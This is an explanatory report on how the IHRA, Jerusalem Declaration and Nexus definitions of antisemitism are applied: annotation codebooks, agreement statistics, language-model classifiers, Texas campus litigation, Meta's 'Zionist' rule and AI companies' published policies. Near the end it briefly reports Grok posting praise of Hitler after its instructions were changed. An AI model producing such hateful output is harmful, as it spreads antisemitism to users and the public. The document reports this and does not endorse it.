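The main finding is that GPT-4o labeled the AMCHA reports better when the prompt included definitions or labeled examples. Its F1 score combines how many of its labels were correct with how many of the true labels it found. Definitions raised this score from 56% to 67% on rhetoric, such as tropes and genocidal language. Labeled examples raised it from 56% to 66% on acts, such as destroying property. One report described chalk graffiti saying "Ye was Right", a reference to antisemitic remarks by the rapper Kanye West. GPT-4o identified the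 historical trope only when the prompt contained definitions.

The examples may not account for all of that improvement, because the prompts with examples also included an instruction to assume that each incident was antisemitic. For suppression of speech, that instruction alone raised the score from 54% to 62%, and the examples added only four more points. Adding definitions made GPT-4o worse at sorting the ADL reports into the simple categories of harassment, vandalism and assault. Halevy and colleagues suggest that the harm from a longer prompt outweighed the benefit of the extra information.

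To avoid prejudging disputes about Israel, the researchers used a one-sentence definition from Wikipedia, with a short explanation of each category. The study therefore does not show whether the IHRA definition or the JDA works better in a prompt.

They also tested whether the models could recognize harmless events, using invented news reports about events such as a Passover seder. GPT-4o labeled none of them antisemitic. Llama mislabeled about 2%, rising to 13% when the prompt included definitions. These reports were easy to classify, and articles from real student newspapers proved much harder. Among 224 articles that mentioned Jews, Israel, Palestine or Gaza, human annotators found 19 that described an antisemitic incident. GPT-4o, using definitions, found ten of the 19 and wrongly flagged 27 others.

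## How consistently people and language models apply the definitions

Researchers and platforms that sort thousands of posts cannot question each speaker, so they turn a definition into fixed instructions. They ask people to label a sample of posts by those instructions, then use the labels to train or test a model. Most such projects on antisemitism start from the IHRA definition. These projects show that trained people can follow detailed instructions fairly consistently, and that language models can often match them on a yes-or-no question. But the instructions settle many points that the IHRA text leaves open, so high agreement does not prove that the text is clear.

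### From a definition to a codebook

Researchers call such instructions a codebook. The IHRA text needs one because it refers to stereotypes about Jews and to images from "classic antisemitism" but gives only a few examples. Jikeli, Cavar and Miehling (2019), in *Annotating Antisemitic Online Content. Towards an Applicable Definition of Antisemitism*, filled the gap with an annex of "inferences". Most of the annex is a catalog of old stereotypes and accusations, such as greed, hooked noses and poisoned wells, which all three definitions would treat as antisemitic. The inferences about Israel are more contentious:

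- Denying Israel's right to exist in its region is antisemitic. The annex derives this by reading IHRA's self-determination example together with its double-standards example.
- Calling a State of Israel racist "per se", or an apartheid state, denies Jews self-determination, although other accusations of racism against Israel may be acceptable.
- Using the term "Zionist Entity" also denies self-determination, because it refuses to acknowledge Israel.
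- Claiming that Israel is committing genocide against the Palestinians, or that Gaza resembles the Warsaw ghetto, is a comparison with the Nazis.

According to the annex, it adds no new concepts to the definition. That is fair for the inference about the Warsaw ghetto, since anyone who mentions the ghetto is talking about Nazi policy. The inference about genocide goes beyond the definition, because a person can accuse a state of genocide with Rwanda or Bosnia in mind rather than Nazi policy. The inference about apartheid does too, because the IHRA definition doesn't mention apartheid, yet under the annex the accusation is antisemitic whenever the speaker means the state as such.

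Under the guideline, annotators also judge the message and ignore the sender's intent. One tweet in the sample was an insult about Jews, posted by an automated account that tweets random lines from Shakespeare. The account has no intentions, but its followers still read the insult. Ignoring intent makes sense for tweets that strangers pass on to one another, but it would not work for the Jerusalem Declaration, whose preamble makes intent relevant, or for the Nexus items that depend on the speaker's reason.

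### From a codebook to labels

Jikeli, Karali and colleagues (2023), in *Antisemitic Messages?*, used this guideline to label 6,941 English-language tweets from 2019 to 2021, found by searching for "Jews", "Israel" and two slurs. Two of eight annotators, all of whom had studied or researched antisemitism, labeled each tweet. They could open the whole thread and look at images and links.

The annotators chose between "confident antisemitic", "probably antisemitic", the two matching negative answers, and "don't know". Anyone who called a tweet antisemitic had to name the section of the IHRA definition that applied. Annotators could use a separate box to record that they personally disagreed with the IHRA verdict, which is sensible because it lets them express their own opinion without changing the label.

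Each pair then discussed the tweets on which they differed and reached agreement on nearly all of them. Some of the differences had come from tiredness or missed context. The team dropped the few tweets that remained in dispute and counted "don't know" as not antisemitic. This left 1,250 tweets, or 18%, labeled antisemitic. The share was 13% for tweets found by searching for "Israel" and 88% for those found with the slur "ZioNazi".

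These choices produce clean labels, but they remove "undecided" as a possible label. Tweets that two experts could not agree on are left out of the data, and tweets that an expert could not judge are labeled not antisemitic.

In the trial behind the 2019 guideline, two annotators judged 172 tweets containing "Jew" or a related word. One flagged 31 as at least probably antisemitic and the other flagged 21. One of them had flagged a tweet by MEMRI, an institute that monitors Middle Eastern media, without realizing that the institute was exposing antisemitism. In another case, only one annotator seems to have read the article that a tweet linked to. Jikeli and colleagues found few disagreements about the definition itself, but they had already discussed such disagreements in earlier trials and written the answers into the annex.

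### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators will agree on some posts by luck. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two people, corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of posts on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is its maximum possible value. Kappa is therefore 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is at chance level.

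Wiedemann and Wehrend (2026), in *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media*, had two coders decide whether each of 400 posts was antisemitic. The coders agreed on about 86%, and their kappa was 0.715. Solving the formula for chance agreement gives

*p*ₑ = (0.86 − 0.715) / (1 − 0.715) = 0.145 / 0.285 ≈ 0.51

If the two coders had each flagged 43% of the posts at random, they would have agreed on about 51% of them. Both would have flagged about 18.5% of the posts, and both would have left about 32.5% unflagged.

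Chance agreement rises when antisemitic posts are rare, because two coders who label almost every post as not antisemitic will agree on most posts. If each coder had flagged only 10% of the posts, chance agreement would have been 82%, and the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of just 0.22. Coders can therefore agree on most posts and still have a low kappa when the category is rare.

Other teams have reported similar figures. In *Subverting the Jewtocracy*, Chandra, Pailla and colleagues (2021) had three students label each post and got a Fleiss' kappa, the version for more than two annotators, of 0.707. The 2023 tweet dataset had a kappa of 0.66 before discussion and nearly 1 afterward. Jikeli and colleagues put little weight on either number because the formula assumes that annotators work independently, whereas theirs met every week to discuss hard cases, and because kappa fell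 in samples where almost all or almost none of the tweets were antisemitic.

Kappa also doesn't measure whether the annotators are right. Two annotators who make the same mistake every time have a kappa of 1. If a codebook classes every call for a boycott as antisemitic, two careful annotators can agree almost perfectly, but someone who prefers the Jerusalem Declaration will think their labels are wrong.

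### From labels to a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns posts to categories, and researchers test it by comparing its answers with human labels. Precision is the share of flagged posts that people had also labeled antisemitic. Recall is the share of the posts people labeled antisemitic that the classifier found. Flagging everything gives perfect recall and poor precision, so researchers usually combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean:

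F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Older classifiers learned from thousands of labeled examples. In *Algorithms Against Antisemitism?*, Steffen, Pustet and Mihaljević (2024) trained several on English-language comments that the Decoding Antisemitism project had labeled with an IHRA-based scheme. A version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored above 0.7 on F1. The researchers had left out comments that were antisemitic only in context, such as "I think you have been told to do this", which could allude to Jewish influence or to a demanding boss. Leaving them out was fair, because a classifier given one comment at a time cannot determine which meaning is intended, but the score therefore does not cover the cases for which IHRA's context clause matters most.

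They also tried Perspective API, a Google service that many sites have used to find abusive comments. It missed most of the antisemitic comments, scoring three quarters of them below 0.5 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. It also gave harmless comments higher scores for "identity attack" if they mentioned Jews or Israel, with a median of 0.59, compared with 0.15 for those that did not.

### Giving models the IHRA text

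A newer method is to put the definition into the prompt and let a general language model apply it. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, tested eight open models this way on a later version of the tweet dataset, with 11,315 tweets, of which 17% had the antisemitic label. The models came out between July 2024 and March 2025, so current ones may well do better. There were five prompts:

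1. a question about whether the post was antisemitic, with no definition;
2. the same question with IHRA's core definition;
3. the core definition and the examples;
4. the full text and the instruction to think step by step;
5. the full text and five specific steps, which the researchers call Guided-CoT.

The five steps imitate how a careful annotator works. The model breaks the post into parts; looks for sarcasm, coded language and quotation; determines whether the author is spreading antisemitism or exposing it; compares the post with the IHRA text; and assesses the author's attitude toward Jews.

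Meta's Llama 3.1 70B achieved the best result, an F1 of 0.66, using the five steps. It judged each tweet 30 times, and the majority answer counted. On the smaller 2023 version of the dataset, its F1 was 0.73. About a third of the tweets it flagged in that version were ones the annotators had not flagged (precision 0.68), and it missed more than a fifth of the tweets they had flagged (recall 0.78).

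Most models did slightly worse with the core definition alone than with no definition, or about the same. Adding the examples improved most of them but made Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 24B worse. Patel and colleagues note that these two did not mention IHRA when asked to define antisemitism, and suggest that their training data may have included less of it. That explanation is uncertain, because a third model that did not mention IHRA did not get worse.

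Removing single steps from the guided prompt suggested that the reminder to follow the IHRA text did not help most models, and that several might have scored higher without it. This was surprising because the annotators had used IHRA to make the labels. The steps that helped covered sarcasm and quotation, whether a tweet spread or exposed antisemitism, and the author's attitude toward Jews. Working out what a tweet's author meant was apparently harder for these models than knowing the definition.

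Patel and colleagues examined 260 tweets that all eight models labelled the same way but human annotators labelled differently. Offensive language or stereotypes accounted for 28% of these tweets, quotations and news reports for 25%, and opinions for 21%. Offensive wording mostly led models to flag harmless tweets, including one with a typing error that turned "likes" into a slur and one about the baseball player Kiké Hernández. Quotations and news reports mostly led models to miss tweets that the annotators had flagged.

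Some of these misses may not be the models' mistakes. One of the missed tweets reported that the television channel France 24 had fired a Palestinian journalist for "exposing Israel's crimes and violations of international law". The tweet's wording doesn't match any IHRA example, and under the Jerusalem Declaration it would be ordinary criticism of a state. The annotators may have seen something in the thread or the link that the models didn't have access to. Some of the models' explanations included requests for more context, and the researchers agreed that it was needed.

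The researchers counted replies such as "Ambiguous" or "Cannot be determined without context" as invalid and left those tweets out of several comparisons. Google's Gemma 3 12B, which often replied this way, gave invalid answers in 15% of cases. Researchers who need a yes or no have to do something like this. But IHRA tells its readers to take the overall context into account, so refusing to decide without it can be the most faithful way to apply the definition.

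### A test on German posts

In a 2026 study, Wiedemann and Wehrend examined which kind of antisemitism a post contains, not just whether it is antisemitic. They collected 125,718 German-language posts about Jews or Israel from Facebook and from Telegram, a messaging platform with little moderation. The posts date from the three months before and the three months after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Their codebook has 26 categories adapted from the IHRA definition and the work of Decoding Antisemitism.

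The researchers tested the models on 803 posts. A student finishing his master's degree at Berlin's Center for Research on Antisemitism labeled all of them. A student of computational linguistics with no special training in antisemitism labeled a random half, and the kappa of 0.715 measures the two students' agreement on that half. The researchers treated the first student's labels as correct, so a model's score measures how well it reproduces one person's judgment.

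The researchers gave fifteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, the codebook with examples for each category. Google's Gemma 4 31b did best, with a precision of 0.86, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.83. It gave the same yes-or-no answer as the expert on 88% of posts, about as often as the second student did. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120b scored 0.79 but ran about five times faster than the top models, so the researchers used it to label the full collection.

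Most of the older models did better when the prompt included the name of the account. A post about an antisemitic attack is easier to interpret if the prompt shows that it comes from the *Jüdische Allgemeine*, a German Jewish newspaper. The newest models gained little from the names and seemed to identify reporting without them. That is an advance on the models in the earlier tweet study, although the F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.66 are not comparable because the language, the codebook and the share of antisemitic posts differed.

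### The categories closest to the four test statements

Four of the 26 categories correspond to the test statements. In the table, kappa measures agreement between the two students, and F1 measures how well gpt-oss 120b matched the expert.

| Test statement | Category | Posts the expert put in it | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "The existence of Israel is a racist endeavour" | Racist state | 17 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
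| 2. "Suspend Israel from international sport for its conduct in Gaza" | Double standards | 3 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 3. "Boycott Israeli goods, universities and artists until Israel complies with international law" | Boycott calls | 17 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| 4. "Replace Israel with one democratic state, with equal rights for all between the river and the sea" | Denial of Israel's right to exist | 15 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

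The pattern is plausible, because a post that calls Israel racist usually does so in plain words that two people can both recognize, while a double standard is seldom visible in the post itself. But the scores are based on very few posts. For double standards, the F1 of 0.17 means that the model found one of the three posts and wrongly put eight others in the category. For denial of Israel's right to exist, it found five of 15 and wrongly added ten. A few different decisions would change either score a lot. The kappas come from only half of the posts, so the one for double standards may depend on one or two examples.

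Some of these errors do not affect the yes-or-no verdict, because a post counts as antisemitic if it is placed in any of the 26 categories. A post that belongs in one category but is placed in another still gets the correct verdict. However, a single mistaken category can cause a harmless post to be flagged as antisemitic.

The way the researchers chose the validation posts also limits the results. A random sample would have contained hardly any examples of the rare categories, so they had models suggest labels, then picked some posts at random and others to fill the categories. The reported scores imply that the expert judged about 36% of the validation posts antisemitic, whereas gpt-oss flagged about 9% of the full collection. The model also flagged about 17% of the validation posts that the expert had cleared. That error rate cannot have held in the full collection, where it flagged only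 9% of all posts, so ordinary posts must have been easier to judge. The validation scores therefore cannot be used to work out how many of the 11,754 posts it flagged were flagged correctly.

Wiedemann and Wehrend revised the prompt after seeing errors in the sampling and labeling rounds, and added examples from the expert's labels, so the posts were not an entirely fresh test either. Revising a prompt this way is normal when data are scarce, but it tends to raise scores. Wiedemann and Wehrend advise particular caution about the small categories.

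### What the codebook adds to IHRA

None of IHRA's eleven examples mentions boycotts, apartheid, colonialism or genocide by Israel, but the codebook has a category for each. It defines some of them narrowly. The apartheid category covers sweeping comparisons with South Africa, often not restricted to the West Bank, and the boycott category covers broad campaigns to isolate Israel economically, culturally or academically. A boycott of "goods, universities and artists" closely fits the boycott category.

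As worded in the published summary, the categories would probably cover all four test statements. "Double standards" includes calling for sanctions on Israel alone while ignoring comparable violations elsewhere, and "denial of Israel's right to exist" includes demanding its dissolution. The IHRA text flags only the first statement and does not settle the other three. A platform that used this codebook could accurately call it IHRA-based while holding its users to a stricter rule than the one their government had adopted.

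People who build codebooks can rightly reply that someone has to settle the open questions, because annotators who settled them individually would produce useless labels. They can also argue that the new categories describe what antisemitic posts about Israel look like in practice, but this assumes that the accusation itself is antisemitic, and supporters of the three definitions disagree about that.

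Genocide is the most important case because any finding about the surge on Facebook depends heavily on it. It was the largest category there after October 7 and had hardly appeared before. In a footnote, the researchers acknowledge that a growing number of observers believe Israel's conduct in Gaza has met the criteria for genocide, but they argue that it probably had not yet done so in the period they studied, which ended on January 7, 2024.

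The caveat makes the label depend on whether the accusation was accurate at the time. Someone who accused Israel of genocide in November 2023 may have been wrong or premature without being hostile to Jews. Supporters of the category can point out that an updated form of the old accusation that Jews murder children also appeared on Facebook, aimed at Israel's army. That is a good reason to flag posts that contain both accusations, but a weaker reason to flag posts that only accuse Israel of genocide.

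Wiedemann and Wehrend considered using the Jerusalem Declaration but decided against it because, they write, many of its distinctions depend on context and on the speaker's intent, which are "usually not observable in text data". This objection is reasonable when only the text of a post is available. However, IHRA's examples also depend on context, and its codebook is easier to apply at scale partly because fixed rules largely replace the definition's instruction to consider context. The experiment with account names also suggests that researchers could give a model some of the evidence needed to apply the Jerusalem Declaration, such as who is speaking.

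### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have labeled the same texts under more than one of the three definitions. The study by Halevy and colleagues kept only types of incident that both IHRA and the Jerusalem Declaration treat as antisemitic, so it could not measure where they differ. So nobody knows whether annotators would agree more or less often under the Jerusalem Declaration or Nexus than under IHRA, or how many posts would get a different label.

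The nearest substitute is a study that compares IHRA with its annotators' own opinions. *Antisemitische Diskurse in deutschen Tweets vor dem 7. Oktober 2023* (Soemer, Miehling and Jikeli, 2026) covers 8,048 German tweets from 2019 to 2022. Annotators could again tick a box if they disagreed with IHRA. They labeled 3.9% of the tweets antisemitic under a strict reading of the definition, and thought a further 4.7% were antisemitic although IHRA did not cover them. Many of these further tweets compared unvaccinated people or Muslims in today's Europe with Jews under the Nazis, which the annotators thought trivialized the Holocaust.

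Soemer and colleagues conclude that IHRA underestimates antisemitism in German online debate. Critics of IHRA usually say that it labels too much speech about Israel antisemitic. Both claims could be true, since a definition can be too broad on one subject and too narrow on another. But the annotators all had training in the study of antisemitism and worked from the same guideline, and people who prefer the Jerusalem Declaration might have judged some tweets differently. The annotators most often cited IHRA's section on self-determination, which they applied to phrases such as "Apartheid-Israel" when the tweet did not refer to a particular event.

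The annotators also treated double standards differently from the 26-category codebook. They thought that tweets calling Israel's government the most right-wing of all, without applying the same measure to other countries, implied a double standard. But they did not label these tweets antisemitic under IHRA, because its examples did not cover this kind of double standard clearly enough. By the same reasoning, they would probably not have labelled "Suspend Israel from international sport for its conduct in Gaza" antisemitic. The other codebook would probably flag it, although both research teams began with the same definition.

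## Rules in force at universities, platforms and AI companies

When an institution uses a definition of antisemitism to enforce its rules, a mistaken label can lead to a student losing a university place or a user losing an account. The same mistake in a research dataset does little harm to the person who wrote the post. Public universities in Texas wrote the IHRA definition into their speech policies in 2024. Meta wrote its own rule about the word "Zionist". The main AI companies rely on general rules about hatred and political even-handedness.

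### The Texas order of 2024

In March 2024, during the campus protests over Gaza, Texas governor Greg Abbott issued *Executive Order No. GA-44* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2024). It directed the state's universities to add the state's definition of antisemitism to their free speech policies and to set punishments for antisemitic speech and acts, which could include expulsion. Universities also had to ensure that groups "such as the Palestine Solidarity Committee and Students for Justice in Palestine" were disciplined for violations. In his office's *Governor Abbott Fights Antisemitic Acts At Texas Colleges, Universities*, Abbott said that "some radical organizations" had done things that had no place in Texas, and that campuses must be safe for Jews.

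The state's definition repeats IHRA's core sentence almost word for word, then adds that "examples of antisemitism are included with" the IHRA text. This changes the meaning, because IHRA says only that its examples "could, taking into account the overall context" be antisemitic. A university lawyer can argue that the context clause still applies because it introduces the examples, but a student reading the policy would have to follow two cross-references to find that clause.

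Three University of Texas (UT) campuses, in Austin, Dallas and San Antonio, added the definition and made harassment, disruption and other violations punishable when committed "because of antisemitism". The University of Houston put the definition in a footnote to its statement that speech does not violate anyone's rights merely because it offends a listener. None of the four campuses' written rules banned a particular opinion.

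### Students for Justice in Palestine v Abbott

Student groups and the Democratic Socialists of America sued, represented by lawyers from the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR). The plaintiffs said they intended to call Israel an apartheid state and its conduct in Gaza a genocide, and feared they would be punished for it. Judge Robert Pitman of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas ruled in the case, *Students for Justice in Palestine, at the University of Houston v. Abbott*, on October 28, 2024.

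The judge first ruled that state immunity protected Abbott and the universities themselves, which left only university presidents and governing board members as defendants and meant the groups could not win damages. He also dismissed a claim about the slogan "from the river to the sea, Palestine will be free". A dean in San Antonio had told a student not to say it, citing the governor's order. The order's preamble calls the slogan antisemitic, but neither the university's policy nor the IHRA examples mention it, so the judge found the threat of future punishment insufficient.

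The judge found that the groups were likely to win on the definition. He wrote that a university may use the word "antisemitism" in a speech policy, perhaps to protect students from harassment, but these universities had adopted a specific definition that labels certain opinions about Israel as antisemitic. He named two such opinions, that Israel is a racist endeavor and that its policies resemble those of the Nazis. Making those opinions punishable, he found, was viewpoint discrimination, meaning that the government had taken one side of a debate.

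The universities' lawyers answered that the policies did not prohibit any specific expression. They also relied on *Tinker v. Des Moines*, a 1969 Supreme Court decision that lets schools restrict speech if officials can reasonably expect it to cause "substantial disruption". *Tinker* was about schoolchildren, and neither the Supreme Court nor the regional appeal court had directly decided whether it governs universities. Pitman assumed that it did and still ruled against the universities on this point, because passionate political argument is a normal part of university life. He wrote that under UT Austin's policy, the university could punish a student for "harassment . . . committed because of antisemitism" if she calmly compared Israel's policies with those of the Nazis in class.

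That example is a little strained, because the policy requires harassment as well as antisemitism, and one calm remark is not harassment by the usual American standard. The stronger point is that students cannot know how an administrator will treat a remark that the rules define as antisemitic, so some will keep quiet.

The ruling bears directly on the statement "The existence of Israel is a racist endeavour". In his main analysis, Pitman paraphrased the IHRA example as calling "the State of Israel" a racist endeavor, although the example refers to "a State of Israel". The word "a", which some readers think protects critics of the existing state, made no difference here. Pitman also accepted that the policies "arguably" covered the charges of apartheid and genocide, which the IHRA text does not mention. He needed only an arguable connection to let the groups sue, so he did not decide that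 the definition covers either charge.

The groups asked Pitman for an injunction blocking the governor's order and every policy adopted to further it, and forbidding the universities from singling them out for punishment. He did not grant it, so the policies stayed in force. He thought the request too broad, since the groups might also break valid rules. He suggested that a later order could stop universities from using IHRA's examples as a guide when punishing speech, particularly if evidence emerged that they were doing so.

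Both sides exaggerated the result. In a statement that appears in AURDIP's *CAIR Obtains Federal Court Ruling Against Texas’ Unconstitutional Crackdown on Student Criticism*, CAIR said the court had held that rules generally forbidding criticism of Israel are unconstitutional. Judge Pitman had found only that the groups were likely to succeed. JNS's *Texas court ruling signals setback for efforts to define Jew-hatred on campus* reported that the court intended to roll back measures protecting Jewish students, but Pitman had left universities free to punish harassment and disruption under rules that apply to every viewpoint.

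### What has happened since in Texas

The Texas Legislature responded with *S.B. No. 326*, which applies the definition more narrowly. Schools and public universities must use the definition, including its examples, when they decide whether antisemitism motivated a student's violation of the code of conduct. According to BillTrack50, the bill passed 29–2 in the Senate and 129–8 in the House, and became law on May 20, 2025. Jewish Texans had testified on both sides. The Texas Tribune's *Jewish Texans disagree on how to combat antisemitism in schools* (2025) reports that supporters wanted action on rising antisemitism in schools, while opponents said the bill would stifle speech and make them less safe.

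The law states that it is not intended to punish constitutionally protected speech unless the speech accompanies actions that break the code. A student who only says "The existence of Israel is a racist endeavour" should therefore be safe from punishment, but blocking a doorway while saying it breaks a rule, and the university must then consult the IHRA examples to determine the motive. This is an awkward use of the definition, because a match with an example does not show why the student said the words. A student who acted out of anger at Israel's conduct would have to rely on the context clause.

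The lawsuit has not produced a final ruling. Duke Law's *Students for Justice in Palestine, at the University of Houston v. Abbott* lists it as still before the federal district court. Law360's *Democratic Socialists of America et al v. Eltife et al* shows that the case has been renamed after a member of the UT governing board.

In September 2026 Pitman ruled for UT Austin in a related case. Ammer Qaddumi, who was on the steering committee of the Palestine Solidarity Committee, had challenged the cancellation of an April 2024 protest and his own three-semester suspension. *Judge rules UT did not violate rights in pro-Palestinian protest* (Priest, 2026) reports that Pitman criticized the university's rushed handling of the protest but found that officials had reasonably expected substantial disruption, partly because the organizers had referred to the demonstrations at Columbia University.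 He also believed the testimony of the university's former president that neither the protesters' opinions nor political pressure had influenced him, and found no proof that Abbott's order drove the decision.

The two rulings are compatible, because the first concerned an opinion that the rules labeled antisemitic and the second concerned an event that officials expected to break rules against camping. But the second ruling weakens the claim that the order explains how Texas universities treated the protesters in 2024.

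### Harvard, Columbia and New York City

The constitutional guarantee of free speech restricts governments, so the Texas ruling would not stop a private university from using the IHRA definition. Harvard agreed to use it in January 2025, when it settled two lawsuits over its treatment of Jewish students. The university now considers the definition when applying its rules on discrimination and bullying. Under its guidance, conduct that would break those rules if aimed at Jews or Israelis can also break them if aimed at "Zionists".

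Columbia acted under federal pressure. On March 13, 2025, federal agencies sent it a list of changes it had to make to keep its funding. One was to "formalize, adopt, and promulgate a definition of antisemitism". The agencies did not strictly require the IHRA text, but they noted that a presidential order already used it, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) recounts. Columbia announced in July that its office for discrimination complaints would use the IHRA definition, and settled with the government about a week later.

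New York City's adoption of the IHRA definition lasted about half a year. Mayor Eric Adams signed the order in June 2025. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, canceled it on his first day in office, along with every other order Adams had issued since his indictment in September 2024. Supporters of the definition nonetheless took the cancellation as a decision about antisemitism.

George Mason University, a public university in Virginia, demanded that its chapter of Students for Justice in Palestine remove a video, citing the IHRA definition in the university's own policy, according to FIRE's *George Mason demands pro-Palestinian student group remove video from social media*. The video included the phrases "genocidal Zionist State" and "from the river to the sea", and apparently imitated the style of a Hamas video. Neither phrase is in the IHRA text. The Hamas style is more relevant, since one IHRA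 example covers calls to kill or harm Jews "in the name of a radical ideology", but imitating a group's videos is not by itself a call to harm anyone.

Few bodies have adopted the Jerusalem Declaration or the Nexus definition, and the Nexus Project does not seek formal adoption. The best-known case is Germany's Left party, whose delegates narrowly voted for the Jerusalem Declaration in May 2025, drawing strong criticism from the Central Council of Jews. A party can use a definition to settle its own position without disciplining anyone under it, which is closer to how the declaration was meant to be used.

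### Meta's rule on "Zionist"

Meta adopted none of the three definitions. In August 2020, more than 120 organizations urged the company, then called Facebook, to adopt the IHRA definition in full, but it kept its own rules. These forbid attacks on people for protected characteristics such as religion, race and nationality, but allow attacks on followers of a political movement. For example, they prohibit "People of 'X religion' are stupid" but allow "Supporters of 'X political movement' are stupid."

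"Zionist" can describe a political position or serve as a proxy term for Jews. Meta used to treat it as a proxy in only two situations. One was a comparison of Zionists with rats. The other was a post whose context made the meaning plain, such as "Today the Jews celebrate Passover. I hate those Zionists." On July 9, 2024, Meta's *Update from the Policy Forum on our approach to ‘Zionist’* (2024) extended the rule. The company now removes attacks on "Zionists" that are not explicitly about the political movement and that include:

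- claims that they run the world or control the media;
- comparisons with pigs, filth or vermin;
- calls for physical harm;
- denials of their existence;
- mockery of them for having a disease.

Under this rule, Meta infers the target from the kind of attack. If a user calls Zionists vermin, Meta presumes that he means Jews or Israelis and forbids the attack, though it would allow him to say the same about socialists. Users who mean the political movement can reasonably object. Meta justifies the rule with its own research, which found that "Zionist" often stands for Jews or Israelis in such attacks. Propaganda against Jews also has a long history of comparing them to pigs and rats, so the presumption is easier to defend for these comparisons than for ordinary insults.

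Meta consulted 145 experts and civil society representatives around the world and found "nothing approaching a global consensus" about what people mean by the word "Zionist." Many understood it as a proxy for Jews, particularly alongside myths about worldwide power. Many others said it usually refers to the Israeli government and its supporters, especially in comments about Gaza and the West Bank. Meta did not publish how many took each view. Its policy partly accommodates both by removing posts that repeat the old myths and leaving up most other speech about Zionists.

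| Post | Under Meta's July 2024 policy |
|---|---|
| "Zionists control the media" | Removed |
| "Zionists are vermin" | Removed |
| "Supporters of Zionism are stupid" | Stays up |
| "Zionists are war criminals" | Referred to the Oversight Board |
| "The existence of Israel is a racist endeavour" | Stays up |

Meta would not remove any of the four test statements under this rule, because none of them uses the word "Zionist" or attacks people. The item on "denials of existence" does not cover "Replace Israel with one democratic state, with equal rights for all between the river and the sea", because it protects a group of people and the statement concerns a state. Meta's rule therefore overlaps mostly with what the three definitions have in common. It is wider than any of them in one way, because it also protects Israelis as a nationality, including those who are not Jewish.

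Meta sent a group of cases to its Oversight Board because it could not decide what to do about "Zionists are war criminals". It normally bans comparing a protected group with criminals. But people often use a nationality to mean a government or an army, as when they complain about something "the Americans" did, and Meta considers such speech generally political rather than hateful.

The Board ruled on three posts in September 2024, the same month as its decision on the river-to-the-sea slogan. It restored a post accusing Russians and Americans of crimes, which it read as a comment on their governments, and upheld the removal of posts calling all Israelis criminals and all Indians rapists. It recommended that Meta allow such accusations when objective signals show that the target is a state or its policies. None of the posts was about "Zionists", so the Board did not directly answer Meta's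 question. By the Board's reasoning, though, there would be a good case for leaving up "Zionists are war criminals" under a video of an airstrike, since armies and governments commit war crimes.

In January 2025 Meta rewrote the policy that contains these rules, renamed it "Hateful Conduct" and permitted more speech about immigration and gender. Its announcement did not mention the rule on "Zionists".

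### The published rules of four AI companies

Besides deciding whether to leave content up, an AI company has to decide whether its model should explain a statement about Israel, argue for it, turn it into a leaflet or give an opinion on it. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The latest version, dated October 29, 2026, sets out five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

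Under OpenAI's rules, the model should still approach questions objectively, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). It may adopt a particular perspective if a user or developer explicitly asks for one, but not because it infers that a person wants to hear it. A user who has mentioned his synagogue should therefore get the same account of the boycott campaign as one who has mentioned her grandparents in Ramallah. In August OpenAI had also clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). This is relevant to the statement "Boycott Israeli goods, universities and artists until Israel complies with international law", which assumes that Israel is breaking the law.

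The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec told the model to avoid hateful content directed at protected groups, but did not name a definition of antisemitism. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi considered the new text similar to the old one in practice, with the order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users fundamentally unchanged. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases. This weakness matters for speech about Israel because almost every case is difficult.

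The order of authority lets someone other than OpenAI supply the missing definition. A university that builds an advice service on an OpenAI model could instruct it to apply the IHRA definition, and a human rights group could instruct the same model to apply the Jerusalem Declaration. Both would have to stay within OpenAI's limits. OpenAI warns that its current models do not yet fully reflect the document (CNA, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*), so they may not always follow the published rule.

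Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude, Claude should be fair to people across the political spectrum, give balanced information on contested questions, and by default not volunteer its own opinion on the most divisive ones. It should also avoid false balance where the facts are clear. Anthropic's separate usage policy bars people from using Claude to promote discrimination on grounds such as religion, ethnicity and national origin.

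Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bars content that facilitates hatred, with exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work. Its guidelines for the Gemini app add that the model should not advocate discrimination against people based on a legally protected characteristic.

xAI, which makes Grok, has taken a different approach to contested subjects. In 2025 it published the standing instructions that Grok receives before each conversation. That July they told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was posting praise of Hitler, and xAI removed the line. The posts were antisemitic under any definition, so a better definition would not have prevented them.

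In these versions, none of the four companies' rules mentions the IHRA definition, the Jerusalem Declaration or Nexus, so the meaning of "hateful" depends on the people who train the model and on what it learned from its training data. That data may favor IHRA, the most widely adopted of the three. Patel and colleagues found that some open models mentioned IHRA when asked to define antisemitism, even though they hadn't been given its text.

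General rules can also prohibit statements that a definition of antisemitism would not cover. A ban on discrimination by national origin protects Israelis from being excluded for being Israeli. Under such a ban, a company could decline to help a boycott campaign exclude Israeli artists from a festival without deciding whether the boycott is antisemitic, but it would also have to decline to help exclude Russian artists. The campaigners would answer that they object to the artists' links with the state, not to where the artists were born.

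### Pressure to adopt a definition

The American Jewish Committee has asked AI companies to use the IHRA definition. One argument supporters make is openness, since a company that bans "hate" without defining it still applies some standard, which nobody outside the company can inspect or challenge. Supporters add that a general ban on attacking Jews may miss the same attack when it is worded as an attack on "Zionists", and that governments and police forces already know the IHRA text.

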